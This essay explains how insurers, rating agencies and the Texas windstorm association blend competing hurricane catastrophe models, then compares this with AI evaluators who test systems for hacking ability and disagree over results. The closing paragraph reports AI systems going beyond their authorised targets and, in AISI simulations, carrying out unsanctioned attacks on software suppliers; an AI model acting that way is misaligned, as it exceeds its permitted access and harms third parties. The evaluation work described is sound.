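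### Choosing one model, or bending it

The actuaries Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) say that when one model is clearly better, an insurer should use it without blending. Which model is better can vary from place to place. Latchman (2014), writing for AIR, describes companies that pick whichever model best fits their own claims for each region and hazard, sometimes county by county.

An insurer can easily use one vendor's model for hurricanes and another's for earthquakes, because the two hazards are unrelated and a computer can simulate each and add the losses year by year. Using one hurricane model for houses and another for shops is harder. Each model has its own list of storms, so a simulated year could have one hurricane hit a town's houses and a different one hit its shops, and the insurer would underestimate its losses on the worst days. The 2014 slides match the two lists by rank, pairing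 the storm that causes the 1-in-250 loss in one model with the storm that causes the 1-in-250 loss in the other, so that large losses to houses and shops occur together.

Imelda Powers of Guy Carpenter calls the choice between adjusting models and averaging them "bend or blend" (Evans 2018, Reinsurance News). Guy Carpenter also uses "morphing" for changing some aspect of one model to resemble another. Storm frequency is the easiest aspect to adjust. In an example from the 2014 slides, a model has 1.76 landfalls a year under long-term rates and 2.20 under near-term rates, an increase of 25%. The insurer believes an increase of 13% is more accurate, so it moves each storm's rate 52% of the way from the long-term figure to the near-term one.

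Adjusting one model's losses to reflect another's takes more care. Suppose the insurer prefers model A's estimates of wind losses but model B's estimates of storm surge losses. Surge adds 18.5% to the AAL in model A and 6% in model B. The crude fix raises every storm's wind loss by 6%, even if the storm causes no surge. The better fix adds 32% of model A's surge loss for each storm to that storm's wind loss. Both methods give an AAL of $24.1 million, but the 1-in-100 loss is $211 million with the crude fix and $206 million with the better one.

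Scaling one model to match another can also give misleading detail. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) gives an example in which Florida storms cause most of model A's 1-in-250 loss, while Texas storms cause most of model B's. If the insurer scales A's losses until its curve looks like B's, the total will match, but the breakdown by state will be one that neither vendor intended. The thorough solution, which Guy Carpenter calls fusion, is to build a new model from the best components of each, but licences usually forbid this.

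### Two ways to average

Insurers can average the models' losses at a given probability, which is called severity blending, or average the models' probabilities at a given loss, which is called frequency blending. The two methods usually give different results.

In Mao's example, two models have 1-in-100 losses of 1,623 and 2,529 (the slides state no units). With equal weights, the severity blend is their average, 2,076.

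For the frequency blend, the insurer averages the two models' annual probabilities of exceeding a given loss, then finds the loss at which that average is 1%. The probabilities below are linear interpolations between the points in Mao's table.

| Loss | Probability in model A | Probability in model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 1.00% | 2.18% | 1.59% |
| 2,076 | 0.66% | 1.54% | 1.10% |
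| 2,180 | 0.58% | 1.41% | 1.00% |
| 2,529 | 0.41% | 1.00% | 0.71% |

The frequency blend's 1-in-100 loss is therefore about 2,180, or 5% above the severity blend's 2,076. If an insurer thinks the two models are equally likely to be right but uses 2,076 as its 1-in-100 loss, it is using a loss it should expect about once in 91 years.

Calder, Couper and Lo explain that frequency and severity blending have different purposes. Frequency blending follows the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. The chance of a loss is its chance under model A times the chance that A is right, plus the same for B. Uncertainty about which model is right then becomes part of the volatility of the blended losses, and so affects the capital the insurer holds. Severity blending is meant to give an estimate that won't be badly wrong. If one model's estimate is 100 and the other's is 200, then 150 is almost certainly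 wrong, but it is off by at most 50 if the truth lies between them.

They illustrate this with a river-crossing example adapted from Lenny Smith of the London School of Economics. Suppose three models each put a deep channel in a different part of the riverbed. Averaging the depths produces a river that is fairly shallow everywhere, which none of the models predicted. Averaging the probabilities keeps some chance of a deep channel at each of the three places.

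Either frequency or severity blending can give the higher loss, depending on the return period. The 2014 slides blend two models whose 1-in-10,000 losses are $94 million and $254 million. Frequency blending gives $192 million and severity blending gives $174 million. At the 1-in-1,000 level the order reverses, with $56 million from frequency blending and $58 million from severity blending. The average annual loss is the same under both methods, apart from simulation noise.

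The more practical difference is that a frequency blend can keep the simulated storms. The blended loss of 2,076 is a point halfway between the curves of Mao's two models, and no storm in either model causes it, so an insurer can't tell which state it came from or what a reinsurance contract that pays storm by storm would recover. When Mao instead blends the frequencies of two models with seven events each, the result contains all fourteen events, with their losses unchanged and their probabilities halved. An event with a loss of 5,000 and a probability of 0.1% keeps its loss, and its probability drops to 0.05%. If the models simulate years, the insurer samples from them. In RMS's example, a 70/30 blend of two 10,000-year simulations takes 7,000 years at random from one and 3,000 from the other.

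This works only if the insurer blends the events themselves. Averaging the probabilities on two finished curves gives the same blended curve but drops the individual storms behind it, a result RMS calls a "dead end". Blending whole years also has a limitation, because the weights must be the same for common and rare losses. An insurer that trusts its own claims history for the 1-in-5-year loss and a vendor's model for the 1-in-250-year loss can vary the weights along a curve, but not within a pool of sampled years.

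### Choosing the weights

RMS argues that equal weights are justified only if the insurer has checked the models and found them equally good. Weather forecasters can average many models so that the quirks of individual models cancel out, but an insurer has only three or four, so one outlier can shift the blended result substantially. Latchman adds that blending a good model with a poor one will make the results worse.

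Insurers could instead give more weight to models that reproduce past losses, but the evidence for doing so is thin and easy to misread. The 2014 slides compare RMS's estimates with trended insurance losses for Florida hurricanes from 1992 to 2005. The estimated total is only 3.1% too low, but Andrew accounts for half of the total, and RMS's estimate for Andrew was within 2%. The estimates were 73% too low for Ivan, 68% too low for Georges, and 33% too high for Jeanne and Frances together. A test on the total therefore mostly measures how well the model fits Andrew, which is probably the storm that every vendor has studied hardest.

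Experts can instead score each model's components, such as its wind field and its damage curves. RMS notes that these weights don't depend on what an insurer covers, so the whole company can use them, but setting them takes a lot of scientific knowledge. With either kind of weight, a manager can favour whichever model makes the business look safer. Calder, Couper and Lo therefore want independent evidence for the weights and approval from a balanced committee. In 2011 Guy Carpenter wrote that the best method for choosing weights was "still unresolved", and the choice is still largely a matter of judgement. The Texas windstorm association's board, for example, gave one of its four models no weight at all.

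Calder, Couper and Lo call it a pitfall to vary the weights within a zone where losses are correlated, even though a model can be good in Florida and poor in Texas. Suppose an insurer gives model A a weight of 70% in Florida and 50% in Georgia. In some simulated years, Florida's storms will come from model A and Georgia's from model B. A hurricane that crosses both states in model A will damage only the Florida houses in those years, so the insurer will underestimate its chance of paying for damage in both states at once.

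Weighting the models differently cannot remove an error that every vendor makes. The Association of British Insurers warned in its guide to good practice that using several models does not always improve accuracy and that insurers should beware of over-simplifying the output, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Using multiple catastrophe models doesn’t necessarily lead to more accurate predictions* (2011).

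### What the blend throws away

If two models both estimate a 1% chance of a loss, their equally weighted blend is 1%, the same as if one estimated 0.2% and the other 1.8%. An insurer in the second case knows much less about its risk, but the blended figure doesn't show this. Latchman concedes that blending "discards the valuable information" in having several views.

Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In surveys and experiments going back to the 1980s, insurance professionals have quoted higher prices when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known. Dietz and Walker (2019), in *Ambiguity and Insurance*, proposed a theory of why a profit-seeking insurer would do this. The insurer must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. If it can't tell how likely ruin is, it may hold extra capital and raise its price to cover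 the cost.

Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, applied the theory to hurricanes. The price of a contract is

premium = expected annual loss + cost of capital × extra capital needed

One approach sets the cost of capital at 10% a year and requires enough capital for a 1-in-200 loss. The expected loss is the average over all the models. To find the capital, the insurer takes the highest and lowest probabilities that the models give of exceeding each loss amount. It weights the highest by α (alpha) and the lowest by 1 − α, adds them, and holds the amount at which the sum falls to 1 in 200. With α = 1 it prepares for the most pessimistic model, and with α = 0 for the most optimistic. Alpha measures how much the insurer dislikes ambiguity, whereas a weight in a blend of models represents a belief about which model is right.

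The main case uses a portfolio of about 5 million Florida homes and 15 models of hurricane activity, which combined global climate models with different ways of translating their output into Atlantic hurricanes. Each supplied storm rates to the same simplified RMS loss model, with everything else unchanged, so the 15 resulting curves reflect disagreement about storm frequency, not damage. The premiums still ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion.

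| How the insurer sets the price | Premium |
|---|---|
| Most optimistic model alone | $8.8bn |
| Frequency blend, equal weights | about $9.8bn |
| Severity blend, equal weights | about $10.5bn |
| α = 0.5 | $11.3bn |
| α = 1 | $13.6bn |
| Most pessimistic model alone | $16.3bn |

The two blended premiums are calculated from the paper's statement that they would need to rise by 15% and 8% to match the price at α = 0.5. At that price, the expected loss is $3.8 billion and the cost of capital is $7.5 billion, so two-thirds of the price covers the cost of holding enough capital to survive a bad year.

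Both blends give a price below the one at α = 0.5, which in Dietz and Walker's theory separates insurers that dislike ambiguity from those that like it. Dietz and Niehörster (2019) concluded in an earlier draft that blending can make an insurer price as if it seeks ambiguity. In the 2020 version, they wrote more cautiously that blending can imply relatively low aversion to ambiguity, possibly ambiguity seeking.

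The caution is justified because one outlying model creates the apparent taste for ambiguity. Under this formula, the severity blend's premium is the average of the 15 models' own premiums, while the price at α = 0.5 depends on the most optimistic and most pessimistic models. The most pessimistic model is an outlier that raises that price. Without it, the price at α = 0.5 is $10.07 billion, slightly below the severity blend's $10.11 billion. Dietz and Niehörster also say that 0.5 is a reliable dividing line only when the models lie symmetrically around a centre, which these models do not.

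The frequency blend stays lower even without the outlier, at $9.3 billion, but the paper's figures for that method need checking. The paper's other case covers 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. It uses one hurricane model, and the ambiguity comes from six vulnerability functions that make different assumptions about how well the houses are built. Premiums ranged from $469,580 for fully strengthened houses to about $1.4 million for houses with no protection. At α = 0.5 the premium was $934,322, about five times the expected loss, and both blends again gave lower premiums.

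Dietz and Niehörster then raised the weight on the worst model until each blend reached the α = 0.5 price. The severity blend needed a weight of 28%, and the frequency blend 69%. The 69% figure does not fit their formula. A frequency blend that gives the worst model half the weight and splits the rest among the other models must produce a probability of ruin at least as high as an equal mix of the worst and best models, so it should have reached the α = 0.5 price at a weight of 50% or less. They describe the rule at one point as an average of losses instead of probabilities, which may explain the mismatch. The size of the gap for frequency blending is therefore doubtful, though their broader point doesn't depend on it. Neither blend includes a term for how averse the insurer is to ambiguity.

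In practice, actuaries add an allowance for ambiguity by hand. Survey respondents described starting from the expected loss and then adding, for example, 25%. Based on the paper's figures, that would have been more than enough for either blend in Florida, but too little for the frequency blend in Dominica, which needed 30%.

The α rule ignores every model between the extremes when it sets capital, and dropping any of the middle 13 models from the Florida set hardly changed the premium. It also ignores how plausible the extremes are, so one bad model can determine the price. Nobody has measured the α that real insurers use. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer compare the prices that various values of α imply and choose one it finds acceptable. This is more orderly than adding 25%, but the choice still depends on the insurer's preference. Dietz and Niehörster also accept that an extra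 margin is reasonable if the insurer suspects that the truth lies outside all its models.

### More caution when more is at stake

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, make the same complaint about averages but want the insurer's caution to depend on how much it could lose. Staff at a large British insurer, whose scientists they worked with, told them that underwriters often inflate the averaged probability of a hurricane because they don't trust it, using a factor that managers choose without much basis.

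They also distrust weights based on skill in reproducing the past. The standard Atlantic database has about 300 storms that reached the United States, and only a third of them were major hurricanes. There are dozens of scoring rules for judging forecasts, and they can rank the models differently, so choosing a rule means choosing between experts who disagree, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. One popular rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). It barely separates forecasts of 0.5% and 1% for a rare event, because both are far from 1 when the event happens and close to 0 when it doesn't.

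The confidence approach replaces the single average with a series of widening ranges. Wider ranges are less precise but deserve more confidence. The insurer decides how much is at stake and, depending on how cautious it is, how much confidence that requires. It then uses the narrowest range that deserves that much confidence and assumes the worst case within it.

In an invented example, an insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer has to hold the full $100,000, at a cost of 5% a year, so the price must be at least $5,000 plus the expected payout. Ten models each give a probability of a strike, and a scoring rule ranks the models.

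| Models, best score first | Probability of a strike | Level at which they enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.70%, 0.71%, 0.68%, 0.74% | Low confidence |
| 5 to 8 | 0.76%, 0.61%, 0.83%, 0.86% | Medium confidence |
| 9 and 10 | 0.91%, 0.92% | High confidence |

The insurer first planned to start the high level at model 8. It moved the boundary after its modellers pointed out that model 8 was built for another region, so that a decision would not depend on that model.

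This contract is the insurer's whole business, so the insurer rates the stakes as moderately high, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given its attitude to caution, those stakes call for medium confidence. The narrowest medium-confidence range covers the first five models, from 0.68% to 0.76%. The insurer uses 0.76%, which gives a minimum price of $5,760. The score-weighted average of all ten models is 0.72%, which gives $5,720. An underwriter who doubled the average for safety would charge $6,440.

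The cost of capital makes up most of those prices. If the insurer could spread the same capital over 20 contracts, the minimum prices would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with the confidence approach and $1,690 with the doubled probability. Roussos and his co-authors conclude that doubling the probability is baseless and expensive.

That conclusion holds only if the ten models roughly cover the possibilities. They range from 0.61% to 0.92%, and the doubled figure of 1.44% is far outside that range. But if hurricane models share errors from the same short record, the true value may be far outside it too. Miller's range for losses was wide enough to make doubling seem less unreasonable, though he studied the size of losses, not the chance of a strike. The philosophers say that where the models capture only part of the uncertainty, even the widest range deserves low confidence, and an important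 decision needs a wider range than any the models support. They admit that there may be little to guide how to choose that range.

The example also uses a scoring rule to order the models, although the paper explains at length why such rules are unreliable. The approach has the advantage of needing only the order, not the exact scores. When even the order is in doubt, the paper suggests adding the models with answers closest to the centre first, but this favours agreement with other models over quality.

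### The case for one curve

Practitioners reply, with good reason, that a company needs results it can add up. According to the 2014 slides, insurers want a single loss curve for buying reinsurance, dividing its cost among departments, managing risk across the company, filing rates and reporting to rating agencies. If the pricing and capital teams use different probabilities, the company can sell a policy that looks profitable to the pricing team but ruinous to the capital team. Calder, Couper and Lo make consistent pricing and accumulation a key aim of their method. A blended event set can go straight into the company's capital model, whereas a family of nested ranges needs a good deal of extra work first.

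A blend also makes an insurer less dependent on any one vendor's revisions. When version 11 raised RMS's AAL for Texas homes by 76%, an insurer that weighted RMS equally with a second model that started at the same estimate would have seen its blended AAL rise by 38%. This benefit is more commercial than scientific, because the blend would have halved the increase whether or not version 11 was right.

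Frequency blending only partly answers the objection that combining models loses information. It carries some of the disagreement into the blended curve, but readers of the curve cannot tell that disagreement apart from chance variation in losses, which research cannot reduce. A single curve makes risks easier to add up, and the insurer can still keep the models it came from.

RMS describes companies that occasionally run a second or third model and investigate when the results differ materially. Guy Carpenter recommends testing how a reinsurance programme would perform under different model results, and choosing one that still performs well. In Mao's example, a company that bought cover up to the frequency blend's 1-in-100 loss of 2,180 would exhaust that cover in about 0.6% of years if model A is right and 1.4% if model B is. Its directors don't need to agree on which model to believe before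 deciding whether they could accept the 1.4%.

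## How do regulators and rating agencies use several models?

An insurer can keep its models' results separate and plan for the whole range. But a rating agency needs a single figure to compare hundreds of insurers, and a legal requirement for how much cover an insurer must hold also has to be a single figure. Most rules for producing that figure average the models' results, so it doesn't reflect how far the models disagree.

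### Rules for averaging

A.M. Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, starts from the straight average when a company submits results from several models, according to a statement that Mao quoted in 2014. The agency will accept a weighted average if there is good evidence for trusting one model more, and it expects managers to explain their choice. S&P, which rates catastrophe bonds, said at the time that it preferred to see results from at least two of the three big vendors, though it still accepted one. (Either agency may have reworded its criteria since.)

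S&P wanted a second model partly to discourage "model shopping", in which a company picks the model that gives the answer it wants. An insurer issuing a catastrophe bond has a strong motive to do this because investors usually want a higher return on a riskier bond. After RMS released version 11 in 2011, an issuer could roughly halve a hurricane bond's apparent risk by switching to a rival model.

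A 2023 Florida law also allowed insurers to average models in rate filings. Before that, they had to pick a single accepted model, and Insurance Journal reports that some in the industry worried that relying on one model was inaccurate and could skew rate requests.

Averaging is a weak defence against model shopping if the insurer chooses which models to average. The Texas windstorm association had four estimates of its 1-in-100 loss for November 2024. The lowest was 17% below the average of all four, and the average of the two lowest was 12% below it. Florida now accepts six models, so an insurer free to choose among them could calculate 57 different averages of two or more.

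Accepting more models can increase the gain from shopping for the lowest estimate. If the models are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower of two estimates will on average be 0.56 standard deviations below the models' common mean, and the lowest of six will be 1.27 below it.

The federal flood program limits the problem differently, by publishing the results of all three of its models so that anyone can compare them.

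### Six sets of weights in six years

TWIA, the Texas windstorm association, must combine the results of four models into one figure every year. State law ties its funding to that figure, so the weights it gives the models help determine how much reinsurance it must buy. *2026 Funding* (Murphy 2025), a memo by TWIA's chief actuary with slides by the broker Aon attached, lists the weights used since 2021. The table applies each year's weights, and those for 2026, to the same four 1-in-100 losses, one from each model, for the buildings insured in November 2024. The last column adds the 15% that TWIA allows for the cost of handling claims.

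| Storm season | Weights | 1-in-100 loss | With claims expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RMS 50%, Verisk 50% | $6.68bn | $7.69bn |
| 2022 | 25% each | $5.97bn | $6.86bn |
| 2023 | RMS 100% | $6.19bn | $7.12bn |
| 2024 | RMS 75%, Verisk 25% | $6.44bn | $7.40bn |
| 2025 | Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, CoreLogic 25% | $5.41bn | $6.23bn |
| 2026 | Highest and lowest 20% each, middle two 30% each | $5.95bn | $6.84bn |

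TWIA has not used the same model weights twice. The 2021 weights give a figure 23% higher than the 2025 weights do, while the highest single-model figure is 45% above the lowest. The choice of weights therefore makes about half as much difference as the choice of model, which averaging was meant to settle.

The weights for 2025 give the lowest figure of the six. TWIA's official 1-in-100 loss had already risen by $2 billion in 2024, to $6.5 billion (Insurance Journal). Growth of 26.4% in insured property explains about $1.2 billion of the increase. In late 2024, TWIA projected that the same weights would give $7.8 billion for 2025 (Gallin, 2025, *TWIA needs $4.227bn of reinsurance & cat bonds for 2025*).

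In February 2025 TWIA's board gave half the weight to Impact Forecasting's model, which had the lowest estimate of the four, and none to Verisk's, which had the highest. The weighted estimate was $6.227 billion including claims expenses, according to TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2025 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner*. The old weights would have given $7.40 billion on the final model results, so the change in weights accounts for about $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion drop from the projection.

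The reported reasons were mostly about money. Gallin describes a contentious debate over TWIA's growth and the high cost of reinsurance. Hurricane Beryl had wiped out TWIA's reserve fund, and some people at the meeting said a lower figure could help refill it. Artemis reports that the need to protect policyholders also came up. These are reasons to want a smaller estimate, but they have no bearing on whether Verisk's model is wrong.

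The board's figure is plausible. It is 9% below the equal-weight average and well inside the range of the four results, and Florida's commission has accepted Impact Forecasting's hurricane model as well as Verisk's. But in Verisk's model the annual chance of a loss above $5.41 billion is roughly 1 in 65, so if Verisk is right, the cover TWIA used to meet its 1-in-100 requirement was too small.

### What the committee had to go on

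Eight months later, Aon presented TWIA's actuarial committee with a test of the latest Verisk and RMS models on past storms. It ran Hurricane Ike (2008) and Hurricane Harvey (2017) through both models and scaled up TWIA's losses from the two storms to present-day levels.

| Storm | TWIA's scaled-up loss | Verisk | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike | $4.25bn | $1.64bn | $1.13bn |
| Harvey | $1.98bn | $2.47bn | $1.51bn |

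Verisk's model overestimated Harvey's losses by 25%, but it was closer than RMS's for Ike and for the two storms combined. Two storms are weak evidence, and real claims include costs that the models leave out, but these results don't support dropping the highest model. Aon also compared the insurance industry's losses from the hurricanes that struck the United States between 2017 and 2022 with a blend of three models, and found that actual losses were on average 1.4 times the modelled ones.

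The slides also compare all four models with the historical record in Texas, but they label the models only A to D, so readers can't use the comparison to decide how much weight to give a particular vendor's model. Under near-term rates, hurricanes bring gusts over 170 mph to TWIA's counties once every 20 years in Model D, 52 in A, 61 in C and 134 in B. Aon estimates that two or three such storms have struck since 1900, or one every 42 to 63 years.

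Models A and C fit that record best, but it contains too little data to rule out the others. At D's rate, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing three or fewer such storms in 125 years, and at B's rate, about a 24% chance of seeing two or more.

TWIA's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2025) states that TWIA has not directly verified the models' accuracy and relies on the vendors' documentation and their submissions to Florida's commission. The model weights used for the Texas coast therefore depend partly on a review that Florida designed for its own hurricanes.

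### A method chosen before the results

For 2026 the committee wanted a figure somewhere in the middle of the models' range, according to Artemis' *TWIA committee recommends model weights to set PML* (2025). Aon's slides offered either equal weights or the method of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state reinsurer. The Fund gives the highest and lowest models less weight than the middle ones, for example 15% each for the extremes and 35% each for the other two. The committee chose a milder version, with 20% for each extreme and 30% for each middle model.

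TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* reports four 1-in-50 losses, ranging from $3.24 billion (Cotality, formerly CoreLogic) to $4.65 billion (Verisk). Their weighted average was $3.74 billion, or $4.305 billion with claims expenses. Equal weights would have given $3.78 billion before expenses, about 1% more than the weights the committee chose after a long discussion. The 2025 weights would have given $3.45 billion.

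For 2026 the board changed the timing of its vote more than its arithmetic. In 2025 it chose the model weights after it had the final results. For 2026 it voted in November, before Aon had run the models on the final list of insured buildings, and it assigned weights by rank instead of by vendor. This makes it harder to favour a model for its result. However, the committee had already seen results from the same model versions on slightly older data, with the vendors in the same order. The state's insurance commissioner can now replace the board's method.

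One weakness of the rank rule is that it treats the highest and lowest models as equally suspect. That makes sense if the models are as likely to be too high as too low, but Aon's figure of 1.4 suggests they are more often too low.

### The 1-in-50 standard

In 2025 the legislature lowered the required funding from the 1-in-100 loss to the 1-in-50 loss, which had a larger effect than any choice of weights. With the committee's weights, Aon's estimates for the property insured in August 2025 give $6.14 billion at the old standard and $3.76 billion at the new one, a difference of $2.4 billion. The highest and lowest models' estimates of the 1-in-50 loss differ by $1.4 billion.

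TWIA spent $416.6 million on reinsurance and catastrophe bonds in 2025 and budgeted $237 million for 2026, according to Artemis' *TWIA Board approve new catastrophe model weights, 2026 PML expected $4bn* (2025). Artemis warned that, with cover only up to the 1-in-50 loss, a major hurricane could drain TWIA's funds and leave the state or its taxpayers with part of the bill. A storm like Ike would be enough to do this, because TWIA's scaled-up loss from Ike is $4.25 billion, above the $3.74 billion in the 2026 calculation. TWIA can buy more cover, but its member insurers would have to pay for it and cannot recover the cost from policyholders, according to TWIA (2025).

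Aon's slides also give the average loss in years worse than 1-in-50. Under near-term rates, this average is between 1.99 and 2.09 times the 1-in-50 loss in all four models. The vendors agree more closely on this ratio than on any other finding, but a comparison of their 1-in-50 losses alone, which differ by 39%, would not show that.

Texas law also addresses a possible conflict of interest, since a broker that sells reinsurance could gain from a high loss estimate. Since 2021 the law has barred TWIA from buying reinsurance from a broker or insurer that helps run a model it relies on, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *TWIA overview*. Aon runs the models, so TWIA buys its reinsurance through a competitor, Gallagher Re. The law does not stop Aon from supplying one of the four models that the board weights.

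### The same four models in the rate filings

TWIA's 2025 premium review included all four models, even though the board had given Verisk's no weight in that year's funding figure. There could be a good reason for this, since premiums depend on the average loss and funding on a rare one, and a model may be better at estimating one than the other. But Verisk's model gave the highest estimate of both losses.

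TWIA's *2026 Rate Level Review* (2026) calculates the change in home insurance premiums that each model would justify. It estimates that hurricane claims will use up 52.1% of premiums under Verisk's model and 37.3% under Cotality's. It then adds 11.1% for other storms and 19.3% for fixed expenses, and compares each total with the 79% of premiums available to cover all three.

| Basis for hurricane losses | Indicated change in premiums |
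|---|---|
| Verisk | +4% |
| RMS | −2% |
| Impact Forecasting | −10% |
| Cotality | −14% |
| Equal average of the four | −6% |
| Insurers' past claims | −13% |
| Midpoint of the average and past claims | −9% |

TWIA's customers appear to be paying too little or 14% too much, depending on which vendor's model is used. Averaging the models equally gives a single estimate without requiring a judgment about which model is better. Including past claims adds evidence that doesn't come from the vendors, but the claims data start in 1966 and include only 16 years with a hurricane.

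For the part of the premium that pays for reinsurance, the review averages only Verisk's and RMS's models. This is probably because reinsurers and investors favour those two, according to Aon's slides, and a reinsurer's price depends on the model it believes. So in 2026 TWIA weighted the same vendors' models in three different ways, for its funding, its expected claims and its reinsurance costs. Each set of weights can be defended, but a board that wanted a particular result could pick whichever precedent supported it.

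### When a whole market relies on two vendors

Most of these rules concern how one insurer should use several models, but regulators also have to worry about many insurers using the same one. Cundy reports in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that, according to data from Bermuda's regulator, almost all insurers there relied on models from two vendors, AIR (now Verisk) and RMS, and a good number used only one.

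Cost may be one reason some insurers use only one model. Under Solvency II, the European capital rules for insurers, a company can calculate its capital with its own model if the supervisor approves, and the catastrophe models that feed into it must meet set conditions. Dickie Whitaker, who runs the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, told Cundy that the cost of getting several models approved had discouraged insurers from using more than one. Oasis provides a shared platform for many vendors' models, so Whitaker has an interest in insurers using more of them. The European insurance regulator, EIOPA, rejected the claim. It said the conditions protect policyholders and that the number of models cannot be the only measure of good practice, but it was exploring open-source models as a way to widen the range.

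Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and J. Doyne Farmer of Oxford University simulated an insurance industry to see what happens when few catastrophe models are available. The simulation included insurers, reinsurers, customers, shareholders and catastrophe bonds. They ran it hundreds of times, with one, two, three or four different models available to the insurers. With four models instead of one, uninsured risk halved, the industry had 50% more capital and 20% more insurers survived. They did not test more than four because computing time was limited.

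Those percentages describe a simplified industry, so they aren't forecasts for the real one. The mechanism is still plausible. Insurers that use the same model share its errors, so one bad storm can bankrupt many of them at once.

This creates a problem for the averaging rules, because insurers that all use the same average also share its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, four insurers would each lose $100 million in a major disaster of any of four kinds. Each of four models estimates this loss correctly for three kinds but puts it at $40 million for the fourth, and each model is wrong about a different kind. Each insurer holds capital equal to its estimate plus a cushion. The table shows how many go bankrupt in a single disaster.

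| What the insurers use | Cushion of $20 million | Cushion of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same model | All four if the model is wrong about that disaster, otherwise none | All four if the model is wrong about that disaster, otherwise none |
| Each uses a different model | One | One |
| All use the average of the four models | None | All four |

The average estimate is $85 million for every kind of disaster, so a $20 million cushion covers every insurer's shortfall, while a $10 million cushion covers none. A regulator that wants each insurer's estimate to be as accurate as possible should prefer the average, but one that mainly fears many failures at once might prefer insurers' estimates to differ. If all four models estimate the same disaster at $40 million, every insurer fails under any of these arrangements.

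Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has gone further than the averaging rules. Cundy reports that its stress tests include catastrophe models from outside the dominant vendors, to check whether insurers rely too heavily on one vendor. The PRA also encourages insurers to adjust a vendor's results to their own view of the risk, and it does its own research to challenge the main vendors. In 2018 it published work on whether hurricanes in the United States come in clusters, which matters to any insurer whose reinsurance might run out after the first storm.

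## Do independent evaluators of AI systems disagree, and over what?

Insurers compare catastrophe models because it would take centuries of real losses to show which model is right. People assessing whether an AI system could carry out a serious cyberattack, or would ignore its instructions, also need an answer before it happens. Several organisations now test the same AI systems, and their results can differ by far more than the four hurricane models do for the Texas coast, though in most documented cases the evaluators were measuring different things.

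### Who does the testing

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own products and publish many of the results. The British and American governments each have a testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among private evaluators, METR estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and the security company Irregular tests hacking ability, often for the developers. The ARC Prize Foundation uses puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

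Independent evaluators mostly publish scores on proxy tasks, which stand in for real harmful acts. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a system has to break into a prepared computer and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise on a simulated network of several machines. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

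Every hurricane model estimates losses in dollars, so an insurer can subtract one estimate from another. AI evaluators report the percentage of tasks solved, the number of steps completed or the length of a task in hours, and there is no agreed way to convert any of these into harm.

### Two versions with one name

AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through The Last Ones ten times, and it completed the attack in three. The Decoder reported that a later version with the same name completed it in six of ten attempts.

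Two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, which confused a public argument in 2026 over whether it was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people who thought the two systems were equally good were relying on results from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic had released the stronger version to its partners in April. Both systems also scored near the maximum on many of the tests, so those tests could not show a real difference between them.

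Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, the April version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The dispute resembles comparing RMS's hurricane model before and after version 11, and clear labels would have prevented much of the dispute.

### Different questions about the same system

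In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap comes mostly from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's own scores show. A faulty installation seems unlikely to be the cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

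| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics contests, average of three | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture the flag) | 46% | 32% |

The two systems score similarly on the published question sets but far apart on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. A developer can choose tests that favor its system, much as an issuer of catastrophe bonds can choose a favorable model, and a system may have been trained on public questions. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

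CAISI's answer also depends on how it weights its tests. It gives equal weight to five subjects and divides each subject's weight among the tests in it. It ran nine tests on DeepSeek, and the three it singles out as DeepSeek's weak spots carry half the weight, because two of them are the only tests in their subjects. CAISI isn't disinterested either. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI's remit includes comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries.

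Evaluators of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, disagreed even about whether it was more or less likely than earlier OpenAI systems to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested whether a system facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The previous system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI systems had.

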